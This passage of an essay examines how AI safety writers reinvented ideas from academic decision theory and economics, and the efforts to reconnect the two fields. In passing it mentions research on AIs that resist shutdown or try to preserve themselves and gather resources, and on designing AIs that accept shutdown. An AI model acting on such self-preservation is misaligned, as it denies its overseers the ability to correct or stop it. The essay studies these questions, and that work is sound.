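Academics might have pointed out more of the overlaps if they had read the safety writers' theories. In the same interview, Greaves said one reason they had not studied these theories closely was that nobody had written them up as precisely as causal and evidential decision theory. It was therefore unclear to her whether they were real competitors or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one. Kollin cited this remark in the exchange with Dai over blind spots, and Dai accepted the criticism of UDT.

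Academics also had little to gain from looking for these connections. Greaves moved from the philosophy of physics to research on global priorities, and described two or three years in which she had nothing close to publication and avoided people who might ask what she was working on. She said such moves are uncommon because universities reward a steady supply of good papers, which are easiest to produce by staying with the same subject. Greaves already had a permanent post, but a young philosopher who spent those years on LessWrong would have been taking a considerable risk.

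Dai was still surprised that no academic seemed to regard combining updatelessness and algorithms as the most promising direction in decision theory. Kollin answered that the academics who had discussed the forum's theories had mostly been critical, and he saw no reason for academics to prefer a less rigorous version of ideas similar to their own. This is a fair answer to Dai, but it doesn't explain why the forum's writers didn't know about the similar academic ideas. At most, academics' lack of interest meant that the writers received fewer corrections from outside.

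### What a search could find

The earlier work was not hard to find. Kollin, defending Petersen's criticism of Dai, pointed out that resolute choice has its own section in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's introductory article on dynamic choice. The encyclopedia is free, and Kollin described it as the first place to go for an introduction to a philosophical topic. Petersen added that authors still cite McClennen's book regularly. Expensive journals and obscure terms therefore cannot explain why this work was missed.

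Dai replied that people had searched. Dai reasoned that Soares and Levinstein must have reviewed the literature for their paper on FDT and would have mentioned anything very similar to UDT. The journal's reviewers had not told them to use the name of an existing theory. Dai also thought they had looked through the papers cited there, including Meacham's, without finding one that contained every element of UDT.

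That defence is partly convincing, but someone searching for the complete combination will pass over a paper that contains half of it, as Meacham's does. If someone had added a line about that paper to the wiki page on UDT at the time, Dai's later forgetting it would have mattered much less.

The search for a precedent for Wentworth's market failed differently, because the searchers had no one who already knew the field. An economist could probably have answered from memory, which suggests that asking an expert would have worked better in these cases than searching longer.

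### Whether AI safety is unusual

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most scientific discoveries are made independently by more than one person, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases of multiple discovery. Of these, 179 involved two people or groups, 51 involved three, and two involved nine. Merton also pointed out that others had repeatedly reached the same conclusion before him.

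Merton later distinguished several kinds of precedent. In a rediscovery, the earlier and later ideas are the same in substance. In an anticipation, the ideas overlap, but the earlier thinker does not draw the same consequences. In an adumbration, the earlier idea only hints at the later one. By these definitions, Wentworth rediscovered Aumann's utility function, while Gauthier anticipated FDT but lacked the idea of a shared computation. Merton also warned that once an idea is well known, people who look for its ancestors will find them everywhere, a risk for anyone who compares forum posts with seventy years of economics and philosophy.

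Academics in this field have also overlooked each other's work, as in the repeated reinvention of McAfee's setting. One participant in Dai's thread said that economists and philosophers who study decision theory mostly ignore each other and have separate examples, styles and standard texts, and that statisticians in different fields give the same mathematics different names. Another thought blind spots were to be expected in a small community writing in its spare time, and were more surprising in a large profession.

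Rediscovery alone therefore does not set AI safety apart, but its writers may take longer to notice their rediscoveries. Howard learned about McAfee's paper before his own article went to print, while 16 years passed between Omohundro's derivation and Thornley's correction of it. However, these are two cases chosen from many, and academics have taken decades to notice some of their own rediscoveries. Nobody has compared the two groups systematically.

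A similar complaint from another part of AI safety supports the explanations based on venue and social ties. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the academic study of how computers handle language, are frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the inner workings of neural networks. In their view, the newcomers tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they do not engage properly with mainstream academic venues. This is only one side's account. Interpretability is an experimental subject with no dispute about the nature of rationality, so the same pattern there would need a more general cause. Some academics have also moved toward the AI safety community. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two interpretability researchers, wrote in 2024 that students there needed advisors and funders needed people to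 fund.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 from the two main conferences on AI ethics. They found that ethics researchers had focused on injustice and present harms, while safety researchers had focused on anticipating risks from more capable systems. Both groups were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two groups share venues but pursue separate agendas, one can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them.

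That warning is part of their framework, and they did not count rediscoveries. They analysed titles and abstracts, which show what a paper is about but not whom its writers cited or had read. They compared safety with ethics, so their results don't measure how separated safety writers are from economists or philosophers who study choice. They also left out blog posts, which usually lack the necessary data, and so missed the posts in which Dai, Slepnev, Wentworth and Garrabrant introduced their ideas. They did cover MIRI, but its papers are more likely than those posts to cite academic work. A study of decision theory would have to trace citations from the forums to economics and philosophy journals, and even then a missing citation would not prove that the writer was unaware of the source.

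## What the separation cost and what it gained

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser tried to connect the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, with academic work. His post, *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, predicted three effects of the essays' sparse citations:

- Readers would think LessWrong's common views were more parochial than they are.
- Readers would think the essays were more original than they are.
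- Anyone who wanted to read further would struggle to find the related academic work.

Muehlhauser thought it obvious that Yudkowsky's essays on probability, evolution and cognitive bias cover textbook material. He thought it less obvious that Yudkowsky's account of free will ends in compatibilism, the established view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. He also listed similar academic work that he thought Yudkowsky hadn't known about.

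In decision theory, the closest academic match was Spohn's work. According to Muehlhauser, Spohn had discovered timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, in publications from 2003 onwards. Both theories represent Newcomb's problem as one of Pearl's causal graphs, with an added node for the agent's process of deciding. They then cut that node off from its causes and compare the expected utilities of its possible values.

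Yudkowsky replied that the post greatly overstated the overlap. Philosophy is so varied, he wrote, that one can often find a conclusion similar to anything, and most of the substance lies in the motivations, arguments and exact form of the conclusions. He also corrected the comparison with Spohn. Timeless decision theory doesn't cut the node off from its causes, but once an agent has observed its own algorithm, those causes give no further information about what the algorithm will output. Muehlhauser amended the post on this point and added that most of the Sequences was probably original.

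A reader of the same post pointed out a larger difference. Spohn had tried in 2003 to show that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be rational, but had no good argument for it. He lacked the idea that a decision is the output of an algorithm and that two copies of the algorithm will give the same output. In Merton's terms, Spohn anticipated timeless decision theory, and Yudkowsky did not simply rediscover Spohn's theory.

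Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether readers overestimated the originality of the Sequences. Muehlhauser said this was the default reaction he encountered, while Yudkowsky had yet to meet anyone who made that mistake. Yudkowsky worried, with some reason, that readers would underestimate the essays' originality. One longtime forum member had tweeted that the Sequences were mostly not original, and another person wrote that Muehlhauser's post had made them much less likely to read the essays. All of this evidence is anecdotal.

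### Costs to safety writers

The best-documented cost of the separation is that a false claim about coherence theorems went uncorrected. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley observed that anyone could have spotted the error by looking up the theorems, yet it seemed to have gone uncorrected for more than a decade. Thornley considers coherence arguments a moderately important part of the basic case that AI threatens human survival. If safety writers had checked the theorems earlier, that part of the case would have been weaker, and researchers might have considered AIs with incomplete preferences sooner.

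Repeated work is also documented, but it seems to have wasted little effort. Wentworth worked out Aumann's utility function again in 2019. If he had known the earlier papers, he would have had results for lotteries from the start. He would probably still have reversed his position on subagents later, because that change came from an argument about agreements that those papers did not contain.

It is harder to show that safety writers were late to encounter known objections. Muehlhauser's example is Yudkowsky's theory of what makes actions right, which Muehlhauser thought had much in common with theories by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Peter Railton, and so had to face criticisms published by 1994. But he also found the theory hard to interpret, and Yudkowsky conceded that his essays had basically failed to explain it, so it is unclear whether those criticisms apply. The forum encountered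 the standard objection about Newcomb's problem early, since Yudkowsky's essay on it discusses the causal theorist's complaint that the problem rewards irrationality.

MacAskill wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many in the rationalist community took FDT very seriously but academic decision theorists did not. The reason for its lower credibility among academics is less clear. In his referee report, Schwarz criticized the FDT paper's treatment of earlier work, but he also rejected the theory's verdicts. Better citations might have helped the paper get into a journal without persuading many philosophers to accept FDT.

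In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its research. It found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so it arranged a review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reports that twelve anonymous reviewers took part, eight of them external. A grant of $3.75 million over three years followed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives the funder's difficulty in judging the work's technical quality as one reason the first grant was not larger.

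Journal referees could have supplied some of that judgement in advance. But the review covered all of MIRI's work on the foundations of agency, of which decision theory was only a part, and the funder also doubted the value of MIRI's approach compared with other AI safety research. The episode therefore shows that outsiders found the work hard to assess, but not how much money, if any, MIRI lost by neglecting earlier literature.

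Other losses are only asserted. The forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* suggests that vaguely stated problems may be keeping extraordinary researchers out of the field, which may be true but is a guess about people who never joined.

Nobody has measured the total cost, which would require estimating what people would have written if they had read more academic work. The most direct evidence is a single post on UDT by Benja Fallenstein, which Yudkowsky praised as original research. Fallenstein said the idea had clicked after reading an academic paper on logical uncertainty that Muehlhauser had linked to in an earlier post.

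### Gains, and whether separation caused them

Safety writers also produced things that academics had not. But we can count such a gain in favour of the separation only if we have some reason to think that closer contact with academics would have prevented it.

Safety writers asked how to write a decision procedure for a machine because they were worried about machines, but they could have asked the same question after reading Gauthier or McClennen. The question was still valuable, and Schwarz takes it seriously in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He accepts that one can ask which decision rule an engineer should choose to maximize an agent's lifetime utility, but he doubts that the answer must be FDT. If someone were set on giving FDT agents only bad options and giving great ones to agents that follow causal decision theory, the engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent.

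New theorems are also weak evidence for separation, since Barasz and colleagues built theirs on the economists' work. In *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, Muehlhauser argued more broadly that academics leave easy results unfound. For example, philosophers did not begin to update causal decision theory with causal graphs until 2003. He attributed such delays partly to academics' incentive to do work that earns tenure quickly. He was puzzled that a MIRI workshop had just found plenty of easy results in decision theory, because academics had studied the subject heavily and could advance their careers by making progress in it.

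A commenter with a background in robotics and machine learning offered a less flattering explanation. The commenter argued that MIRI could easily prove new results about agents like FairBot because it had invented the theory of such agents and nobody else studied it. The commenter compared this to a high-school hobby of inventing mathematical objects and studying their properties. In the commenter's experience of established fields, somebody had already explored almost every promising idea, and progress usually came from combining several tools that few people knew.

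Christiano, who had worked with MIRI, partly agreed. He called the FairBot work a toy problem where fast progress should be expected. He described UDT and related theories as "a clear step forward for a very idiosyncratic problem", and thought there was a reasonable case for studying that problem. The commenter's objection has since lost some force. Oesterheld, Critch, and Duclaux and colleagues have all extended the study of programs like FairBot, so MIRI is no longer the only audience for its theorems.

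Freedom from settled academic opinion is the gain most likely to have depended on the separation. Dai stopped trying to design an updateless theory that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem after encountering a community that rejected the philosophers' view. A student whose supervisor took both boxes might have found this harder, although some philosophers had for decades defended taking only one.

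The same freedom made it easy to dismiss experts for bad reasons. In the comments on *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, one reader complained that LessWrong's writers treated free will as a solved problem when philosophers still disagreed about it. Another asked why anyone should give weight to philosophers who would take both boxes. The first replied that most specialists in decision theory would take both boxes and know the argument that one-boxers end up rich. Anyone who dismisses these specialists for that choice is assuming an answer to the question they are experts on.

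Memorable names are a smaller gain. A reader of the Sequences who already knew most of the ideas said the essays' catchy phrases made those ideas easier to recall and use. But writers can keep this benefit and avoid the drawbacks of an unfamiliar label by also giving the standard name. Academics coin vivid names too, including "money pump" and "Dutch book".

The forum's way of dividing problems may be more useful. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the 2026 post that proposed the name "commitment theory", treats two questions as independent. One is what an agent should suppose would be different if it acted differently. The other is whether it should do what it would earlier have committed itself to doing. On this scheme, Spohn, Poellinger and Hedden address supposition, while Gauthier, Fisher, McClennen and Meacham address commitment. This makes clear that someone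 could combine, say, Hedden's view of supposition with Meacham's view of plans. The post also warns that its author, despite knowing which academic works to compare, had not fully read any of them.

### What academics missed

The separation had disadvantages for academics as well. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Naudé (2023) argues that economists have contributed little to AI alignment. He quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who wrote in 2018 that the ideas behind the fear of losing control over AI are "profoundly economic", although economists had paid them little attention.

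Naudé thinks economists could learn from how AI researchers put expected utility into practice. Economists usually ask which choice is best and say little about how an agent finds it. AI researchers have to supply a method that a computer can finish running. They also study many agents that learn at the same time. Each agent's adjustments change the situation facing the others, so researchers cannot assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium.

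One of Naudé's formulas shows how the cost of thinking can enter a decision. An agent starts with default probabilities p₀ of choosing each option and can move to new probabilities p, but moving takes computation. It maximizes

(1 − β) × E[U] − β × D(p‖p₀),

where E[U] is expected utility, β is the weight on the cost of computation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p has moved from p₀. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and the agent would choose between them at even odds by default. Ordinary expected utility theory tells it always to take the better one. If β is ½, it is best for this agent to take the better option only about 73% of the time, because more reliable choices would cost more than they gained. If β is 0.1, it takes the better option more than 99.9% of the time.

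Naudé took this formula from a paper on neural networks, but he notes that it is consistent with a model of limited attention that the economist Christopher Sims published in 2003. Economists therefore already had the idea that thinking uses limited resources, and they may have more to learn from AI researchers' methods of computation than from this idea.

Naudé's paper also shows that mistakes can survive in both literatures. He writes that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from completeness, transitivity and continuity. This leaves out independence, which matters because Garrabrant's rule for the couple choosing a city meets those three conditions but does not maximize expected utility. Naudé also cites a forum post by Shah for the claim that agents who don't try to maximize expected utility may be open to exploitation. Thornley had published the criticism of coherence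 theorems only a month before Naudé's paper. An economist who had been following the forum's dispute could have stated the claim with its conditions.

More recent work in economics uses the same theory more carefully. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes representation theorems as a foundation for evaluating AI models. An evaluator tests whether a model's behaviour satisfies the theorems' axioms before describing the model as maximizing anything. This avoids the weak step in the coherence argument, which is the assumption that a capable model will satisfy the axioms.

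### How much academia contributed to AI safety

The balance of costs and gains also depends on how much of AI safety's progress came from academia. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post by a PhD student, argues that academics in neighbouring fields contributed about as much as the researchers in and around effective altruism who worked on AI safety directly. It estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. It then asks what share of their work helped with the safety of very advanced systems:

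share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to increase capabilities, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safer. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps make current systems safer, and SL is the part of safety research on current systems that also helps with advanced AI.

Suppose there are 90,000 researchers, C is 80%, S and CS are each 5%, and SL is 10%. The share is then 0.004 + 0.005, or 0.9%, which is 810 researchers. The post treats academic work as 80% less effective than direct work on advanced AI, which reduces the figure to 162. For comparison, one survey of safety research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. But if SL were 1%, the result would be only 16, and nobody knows the true value.

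Buck Shlegeris gave the post's estimate of relative contributions about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of its core problems. He guessed that direct safety researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With 110 of them and the illustrative 810 academics, each academic's work would be about 94% less effective than a direct researcher's, rather than 80%.

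He also questioned the post's examples. Its author had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, then judged two pieces of direct safety work from 2019 alone to be more significant. The author replied that the nine were just notable examples, not a systematic list.

The post also counts academia's supply of senior researchers as an advantage for mentoring, while Shlegeris doubted that they would have useful things to say about safety. *The role of academia in AI Safety* agrees with the post and argues that publishing papers gives researchers the close feedback they need. Schwarz's report on the FDT paper is a good example. He identified two incompatible definitions of the theory, which would matter to someone trying to program it.

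The headcount covers only technical AI research, so it omits the economists and philosophers whose work bears on decision theory. Tracing particular ideas is a better way to see their contribution. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz were not trying to make AI safe, but Barasz and colleagues built on their work. Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on incomplete preferences, which economists had studied for other reasons. In both cases, people concerned with AI safety applied earlier academic work. Such work can therefore help, but Shlegeris's claim was about the core problems of alignment, and safety researchers disagree about whether decision theory is one of them.

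## What has been tried to reconnect the two literatures

An attempt to reconnect the two literatures should either reveal a missed connection or produce work that people on both sides read. Since 2012, safety organisations and forum members have paid philosophers to study AI safety, offered prizes and bounties, matched forum terms to academic ones and planned a journal. Some now use AI systems to summarise academic papers.

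### Paying philosophers to cross over

In 2012 the Singularity Institute gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write an introductory paper on timeless decision theory. Muehlhauser explained in *Funding Good Research* (2012) that the job was hard because Briggs would have to fit about 200 pages of material into the 20 or 30 that a journal would accept. One reader thought it would be most valuable if Briggs found that the theory did not work. Another suggested instead offering a prize, open to every discipline, and publishing the best entries in a special issue of a journal. The theory's successor, functional decision theory (FDT), first appeared in a leading philosophy journal in 2020, in a paper by Levinstein and Soares.

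The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried the idea on a larger scale in 2023. According to its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, it asked academic philosophers to look for unclear concepts in the safety literature, analyse them using relevant philosophy, and publish the results to guide technical research.

Thornley's February 2023 post on coherence theorems is the earliest output the Center lists. It meets both parts of the test. Thornley told safety writers what the theorems they had been citing assume, and leading safety researchers read the post and argued with it. Thornley was also new to the subject. The University of Oxford's page *Elliott Thornley* lists a doctorate finished in 2022 and papers mostly on population ethics. On LessWrong, Thornley posts as EJT and writes in the profile that future work will mostly be about AI. Thornley might have changed subject anyway,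 but the timing suggests that the fellowship helped.

Another fellow, J. Dmitri Gallow, examined the claim that an AI with almost any goal will try to preserve itself and gather resources. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne later cited Gallow for showing that some of the usual arguments for this claim may fail in traditional decision theory, at least if we know nothing about the AI's goals. This citation is weaker evidence that the work reached both literatures, because Simon Goldstein was also in the fellowship.

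The programme did bring the two groups into contact. The fellows posted drafts on the Alignment Forum for comment, in a series called *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. Rohin Shah and David Krueger spoke to them, as did the philosophers Hilary Greaves, Lara Buchak and Peter Railton.

The fellowship also led to work in philosophy journals. Cameron Kirk-Giannini, a fellow from Rutgers University, edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (Center for AI Safety, *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*). *Artificial Intelligence* (D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2025), a survey of approaches to AI safety published in *Philosophy Compass*, covers the problem of building systems that do not resist shutdown, which philosophers can now learn about without reading a forum.

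Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop on another subject and some competition prizes. The Center counted 18 papers, so the fellowship's share of the grant was at most about $80,000 per paper. Many of these papers were not about decision theory.

The Center lists no cohort after 2023, but other programmes have continued. In spring 2025, the Future Impact Group (FIG) recruited postgraduate students for projects that included decision theory, and Thornley was one of the project leaders. PIBBSS, a research initiative that described its second fellowship in *Retrospective*, recruits from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a much larger fund, the Alignment Project, which offers up to £1 million to researchers in disciplines from computer science to cognitive science,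 according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). An economist who studies incomplete preferences might fit into PIBBSS or the Alignment Project, but neither was set up to find such people.

### Prizes for research and bounties for references

In late 2022 the AI Alignment Awards invited short essays on two problems, including how to build an AI that accepts being shut down. Open Philanthropy recommended $75,000 for the shutdown contest. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) named newcomers to alignment as the main target audience.

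The contest was not designed to connect entries with earlier research. An early version of the rules gave half the marks for addressing a core problem, a quarter for understanding it, a quarter for stating the proposal's limits and none for relating the proposal to existing work. The organisers wanted entries of only 500 words and knew of only a handful of serious attempts at the two problems. In the comments, a researcher who had searched the literature on shutdown in 2019 objected that forum writers ignored papers with mathematical proofs and debated informal proposals instead. Another reader asked for links and got an annotated list, mostly of AI safety research. The forum was therefore overlooking its own field's papers as well as those of economists.

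Several commenters also criticised the choice of judges. One counted a single first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference among the four of them. The organisers answered that they had chosen people who had thought hard about these problems, and that the contest was not mainly for established researchers. But judges from one small community may not recognise an idea from outside it. In *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), Wentworth praised one entry for an idea that was "novel-to-me", a structured way to represent how some of a person's values serve other values. Because his comments were published, a reader was able to point out two papers on this by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham.

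The contest did better with Thornley's entry on incomplete preferences, which won $16,000, the largest of the seven main prizes, in a field of 118 entries. A contest gives its judges a reason to read unfamiliar work closely, and Wentworth, one of the judges, later wrote a long argument against incomplete preferences. That argument led to Thornley's reply and Petersen's theorems. Soares, another judge, wanted Thornley to say more about the consequences of violating the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and Petersen's work partly did so.

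It is hard to say how much of this the prize caused. *AI safety prizes*, a forum post that weighs the case for more such prizes, concedes that a prize does not necessarily cause the winning work. Thornley was a fellow at the Center for AI Safety while the contest was open and had already published the post on coherence theorems.

A bounty for references is a cheaper and more direct remedy. In *$100/$50 rewards for good references*, Armstrong (2021) offered $50 for the first relevant reference on a machine learning question and $100 for the best one. Armstrong wanted a system that could find several goals that fit the same experience. For example, in a video game where the coin is always at the far right, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Two readers won rewards. One restated the question in the field's own terms and suggested several lines of work. The other recommended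 a paper that used several reward models and asked people for more feedback when the models disagreed.

The bounty for a paper on markets without a utility function turned up nothing, although economists had covered the subject since 1953. This was probably because LessWrong has many readers who know machine learning but far fewer who know the theory of demand.

Larger searches also raise a coordination problem. *Consider paying for literature or book reviews* points out that few people will pledge money to a shared bounty if they doubt that anyone will claim it, or if they can read the result without paying. It suggests that writers instead advertise reviews they would write for a stated price. They could use a dominant assurance contract, which refunds backers and pays them a bonus if too few people sign up. This might fund a survey of the literature on incomplete preferences, but someone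 would first have to suspect that such a literature existed.

### Matching the terms

Arepo's 2024 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum was an attempt to collect the connections in one place. Each answer was to name one community idea, and replies would give its closest academic equivalent, preferably with papers. Arepo asked people not to vote down answers, because an idea for which nobody could find an equivalent would count as evidence against the charge of reinvention. These are some of the results:

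| Forum term | What it refers to | Academic match that readers proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless decision theory | Following the policy that looked best before any observation | Resolute choice |
| Logical decision theory | The family that includes FDT | Spohn's version of causal decision theory |
| Moloch | Competition that leaves everyone worse off | Tragedy of the commons, though one reader disagreed |
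| Cluster in thingspace | A word's meaning as a group of similar things | The sorites paradox, or Wittgenstein's family resemblances |
| Scout mindset | Wanting to see things as they are | None |

Anthony DiGiovanni supplied both of the thread's decision theory entries and cited an earlier comment that had made the same connections, so the thread spread known connections more widely but found no new ones. Nobody added entries on coherence arguments, committees of subagents or programs that read each other's code.

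Arepo planned to copy the answers into a Google sheet, keep it up to date and share it. One reader warned that such sheets almost always become outdated and recommended a wiki, which would not depend on a single editor. Another asked whether a wiki would do better. The discussion stopped on 2 November 2024, and the thread has no link to a finished sheet. A wiki has worked in at least one case, since LessWrong's page on conservation of expected evidence gives both standard names.

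Even a well-kept table of matching terms can mislead if it has only two columns, and a useful one would need a third for the differences. For example, resolute choice requires an agent to have made a plan, while UDT does not, and Meacham's theory is a closer match to UDT. DiGiovanni acknowledged part of the difficulty, writing that people use "UDT" in different senses and that its formal definition was unclear.

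Academics can explain such differences when they answer on the forums. A LessWrong commenter wrote that the same "updatelessness trick" defeats every money pump. Thornley replied that "resolute choice" was a better name for making a plan and sticking to it, because a person can do that while still updating her beliefs. He added that "updatelessness" in posts on UDT seemed to mean something importantly different. He also cited Gustafsson's objection that a resolute agent with cyclic preferences must act against them, and noted that the objection does not apply to incomplete preferences. This correction depended on an expert happening to read the comment.

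### Reviewing work before it appears

Peer review leaves that less to chance, because an editor chooses the readers. The usual objection is delay. In Transformer's article on the field's insularity, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likens to three years elsewhere. Reviewing is also difficult and unpaid, and some overworked academics hand it to ChatGPT. In the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one reader argued that academia might solve alignment in 100 years when people need a solution in 10, and that its incentives favour small, quickly finished problems. The post's author replied that academia demands well-defined problems and concrete solutions, and that safety research needs both.

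The argument about speed applies less to decision theory than to experiments on the latest models. Aumann's paper on completeness was as relevant in 2019 as in 1962. But delay has caused trouble here too, since Meacham's theory was still waiting for publication when Dai posted UDT. Preprints avoid most of this delay, because readers can see a paper before referees finish with it.

At ILIAD, a series of alignment conferences, some safety researchers started a journal to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. Its first issue had nine papers, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025). The journal hosts no public comments because it lacks the resources to moderate them. A reader asked it to link to forum discussions instead. This would help, because Thornley, Petersen and Kollin all used comments to point out overlaps between the two literatures.

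In *An Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) then announced a more ambitious project, a journal that would begin with foundational research, including the theory of agents, and aim eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. They planned to take the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. According to a second post, also titled *An Alignment Journal* (2026), the editors want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. They also intend to announce each paper under review and let any researcher volunteer to assess it, so a specialist in dynamic choice could offer to review a paper without being invited.

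The journal would pay its reviewers. Under one proposed scale, a review earns $100 plus $20 a page, and this amount is doubled if the review is excellent. Reviewers earn another $100 for each week the review is early and $300 for writing a public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with a summary, would earn $1,000 for the review, $200 for being early and $300 for the summary, or $1,500 in total. The founders think about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They acknowledge that payment could cause disputes over quality or make the journal look untrustworthy, and that some government employees and foreign students could not accept it.

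The public summary, or "reviewer abstract", is the feature most relevant to reinvention, because reviewers are asked to describe in it how the paper relates to earlier work. The founders tested the idea at the 2025 conference, and one of their examples is a paper on UDT in which Abram Demski gives conditions under which an updateless agent would not want to change its own decision theory. In his reviewer abstract, Daniel Herrmann warns that the proofs rely on strong assumptions, and that the framework suits UDT too well to settle the dispute with theories that update. These warnings are useful to a philosopher, but neither abstract mentions the philosophers' term "self-recommendation" or Skyrms's 1982 discussion. In his own abstract, Demski credits the question of whether a decision theory would choose itself to Yudkowsky in 2010, though he may cite the philosophical work elsewhere in the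 paper.

The journal may also exclude some of the work that most needs this kind of review. When a reader asked whether it would accept abstract philosophy, the founders replied that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new technical journal. They had not ruled it out, though, and invited someone to compile a list of philosophical papers that would show what to include. Another reader told them that phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing" made the announcement sound as if it were written for LessWrong. They answered that they were trying to reach both academics and LessWrong readers, and that this was just how they tended to talk.

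### Asking an AI

In August 2026, Vasco Grilo published an Effective Altruism Forum post with Claude Opus 5's summary of Hammond's 1988 paper on decision trees and expected utility. Hammond called it a very good summary of the most important parts. Another forum post that year included a summary of Elga and Gustafsson's paper on ambiguity, written by an earlier version of Claude. Elga took a quick look at the summary and saw no problems.

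DiGiovanni, who had supplied the decision theory entries in Arepo's thread, found the first version of the Hammond summary hard to follow. He cited the phrase "the norm reveals a choice function" as an example and said unexplained jargon was a common fault in such summaries. Grilo had Claude rewrite it with clearer premises and posted the new version about an hour later.

DiGiovanni also asked whether Hammond had shown that agents should have complete preferences, or only that we can describe their behaviour as if they did. Grilo, who had only skimmed the paper, agreed with the second reading and quoted Claude's explanation. Under Hammond's decision rule, two options may both be acceptable. An agent could treat them this way because it is indifferent between them or because it cannot compare them, so Claude concluded that we cannot use the theorem to distinguish the two cases.

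That is true of a single choice but not of several choices together, as the options from the money pump for completeness show. A⁻ is worse than A, and the agent cannot rank B against either. If it is offered all three at once, it may take A or B but not A⁻. If it must first either take A or wait for a choice between B and A⁻, it may wait and then take A⁻. The same three outcomes are available in both cases, but A⁻ is acceptable only in the second. Hammond's conditions forbid this. They also forbid the agent from avoiding A⁻ by remembering that it turned down A. The theorem therefore implies that an agent with the kind of incomplete preferences Thornley wants to give an AI must break one of Hammond's conditions.

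Nobody in the thread pointed this out, and nothing suggests that Hammond saw Claude's later explanation. DiGiovanni was still right that a theorem about behaviour does not tell an agent how to deliberate. But the mistake concerned completeness, the axiom at the centre of the forum's dispute, and a reader who relied on the exchange would have concluded that Hammond's argument posed no problem for Thornley's proposal.

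These summaries helped people understand papers they already knew about. Finding a paper they don't know about, written in different terms, is a separate task, and AI systems have had some success at it in mathematics. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, had listed them as open because he did not know of any solution.

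Judging whether an idea is new seems harder for these systems. AAAI, a large AI conference, added an AI review to every paper that went to full review for its 2026 meeting. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, but the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance. Software is also more reliable at checking that a cited paper exists than at checking that the paper supports the claim.

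Nobody seems to have tested how often AI systems find earlier work in decision theory under another name, or how often they make up such work. Using a known case, a researcher could give a model Wentworth's 2019 post without its comments and see whether it names the work by Aumann and by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok. But current models have probably been trained on the later discussions in which people made the connection, so a fair test would need new posts whose overlap with earlier work experts had identified but not yet published.

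The planned alignment journal is using language models to suggest reviewers, and its founders call the early results promising. The suggestions could help a paper reach a reviewer who already knows the older work, and an editor can easily dismiss bad ones.
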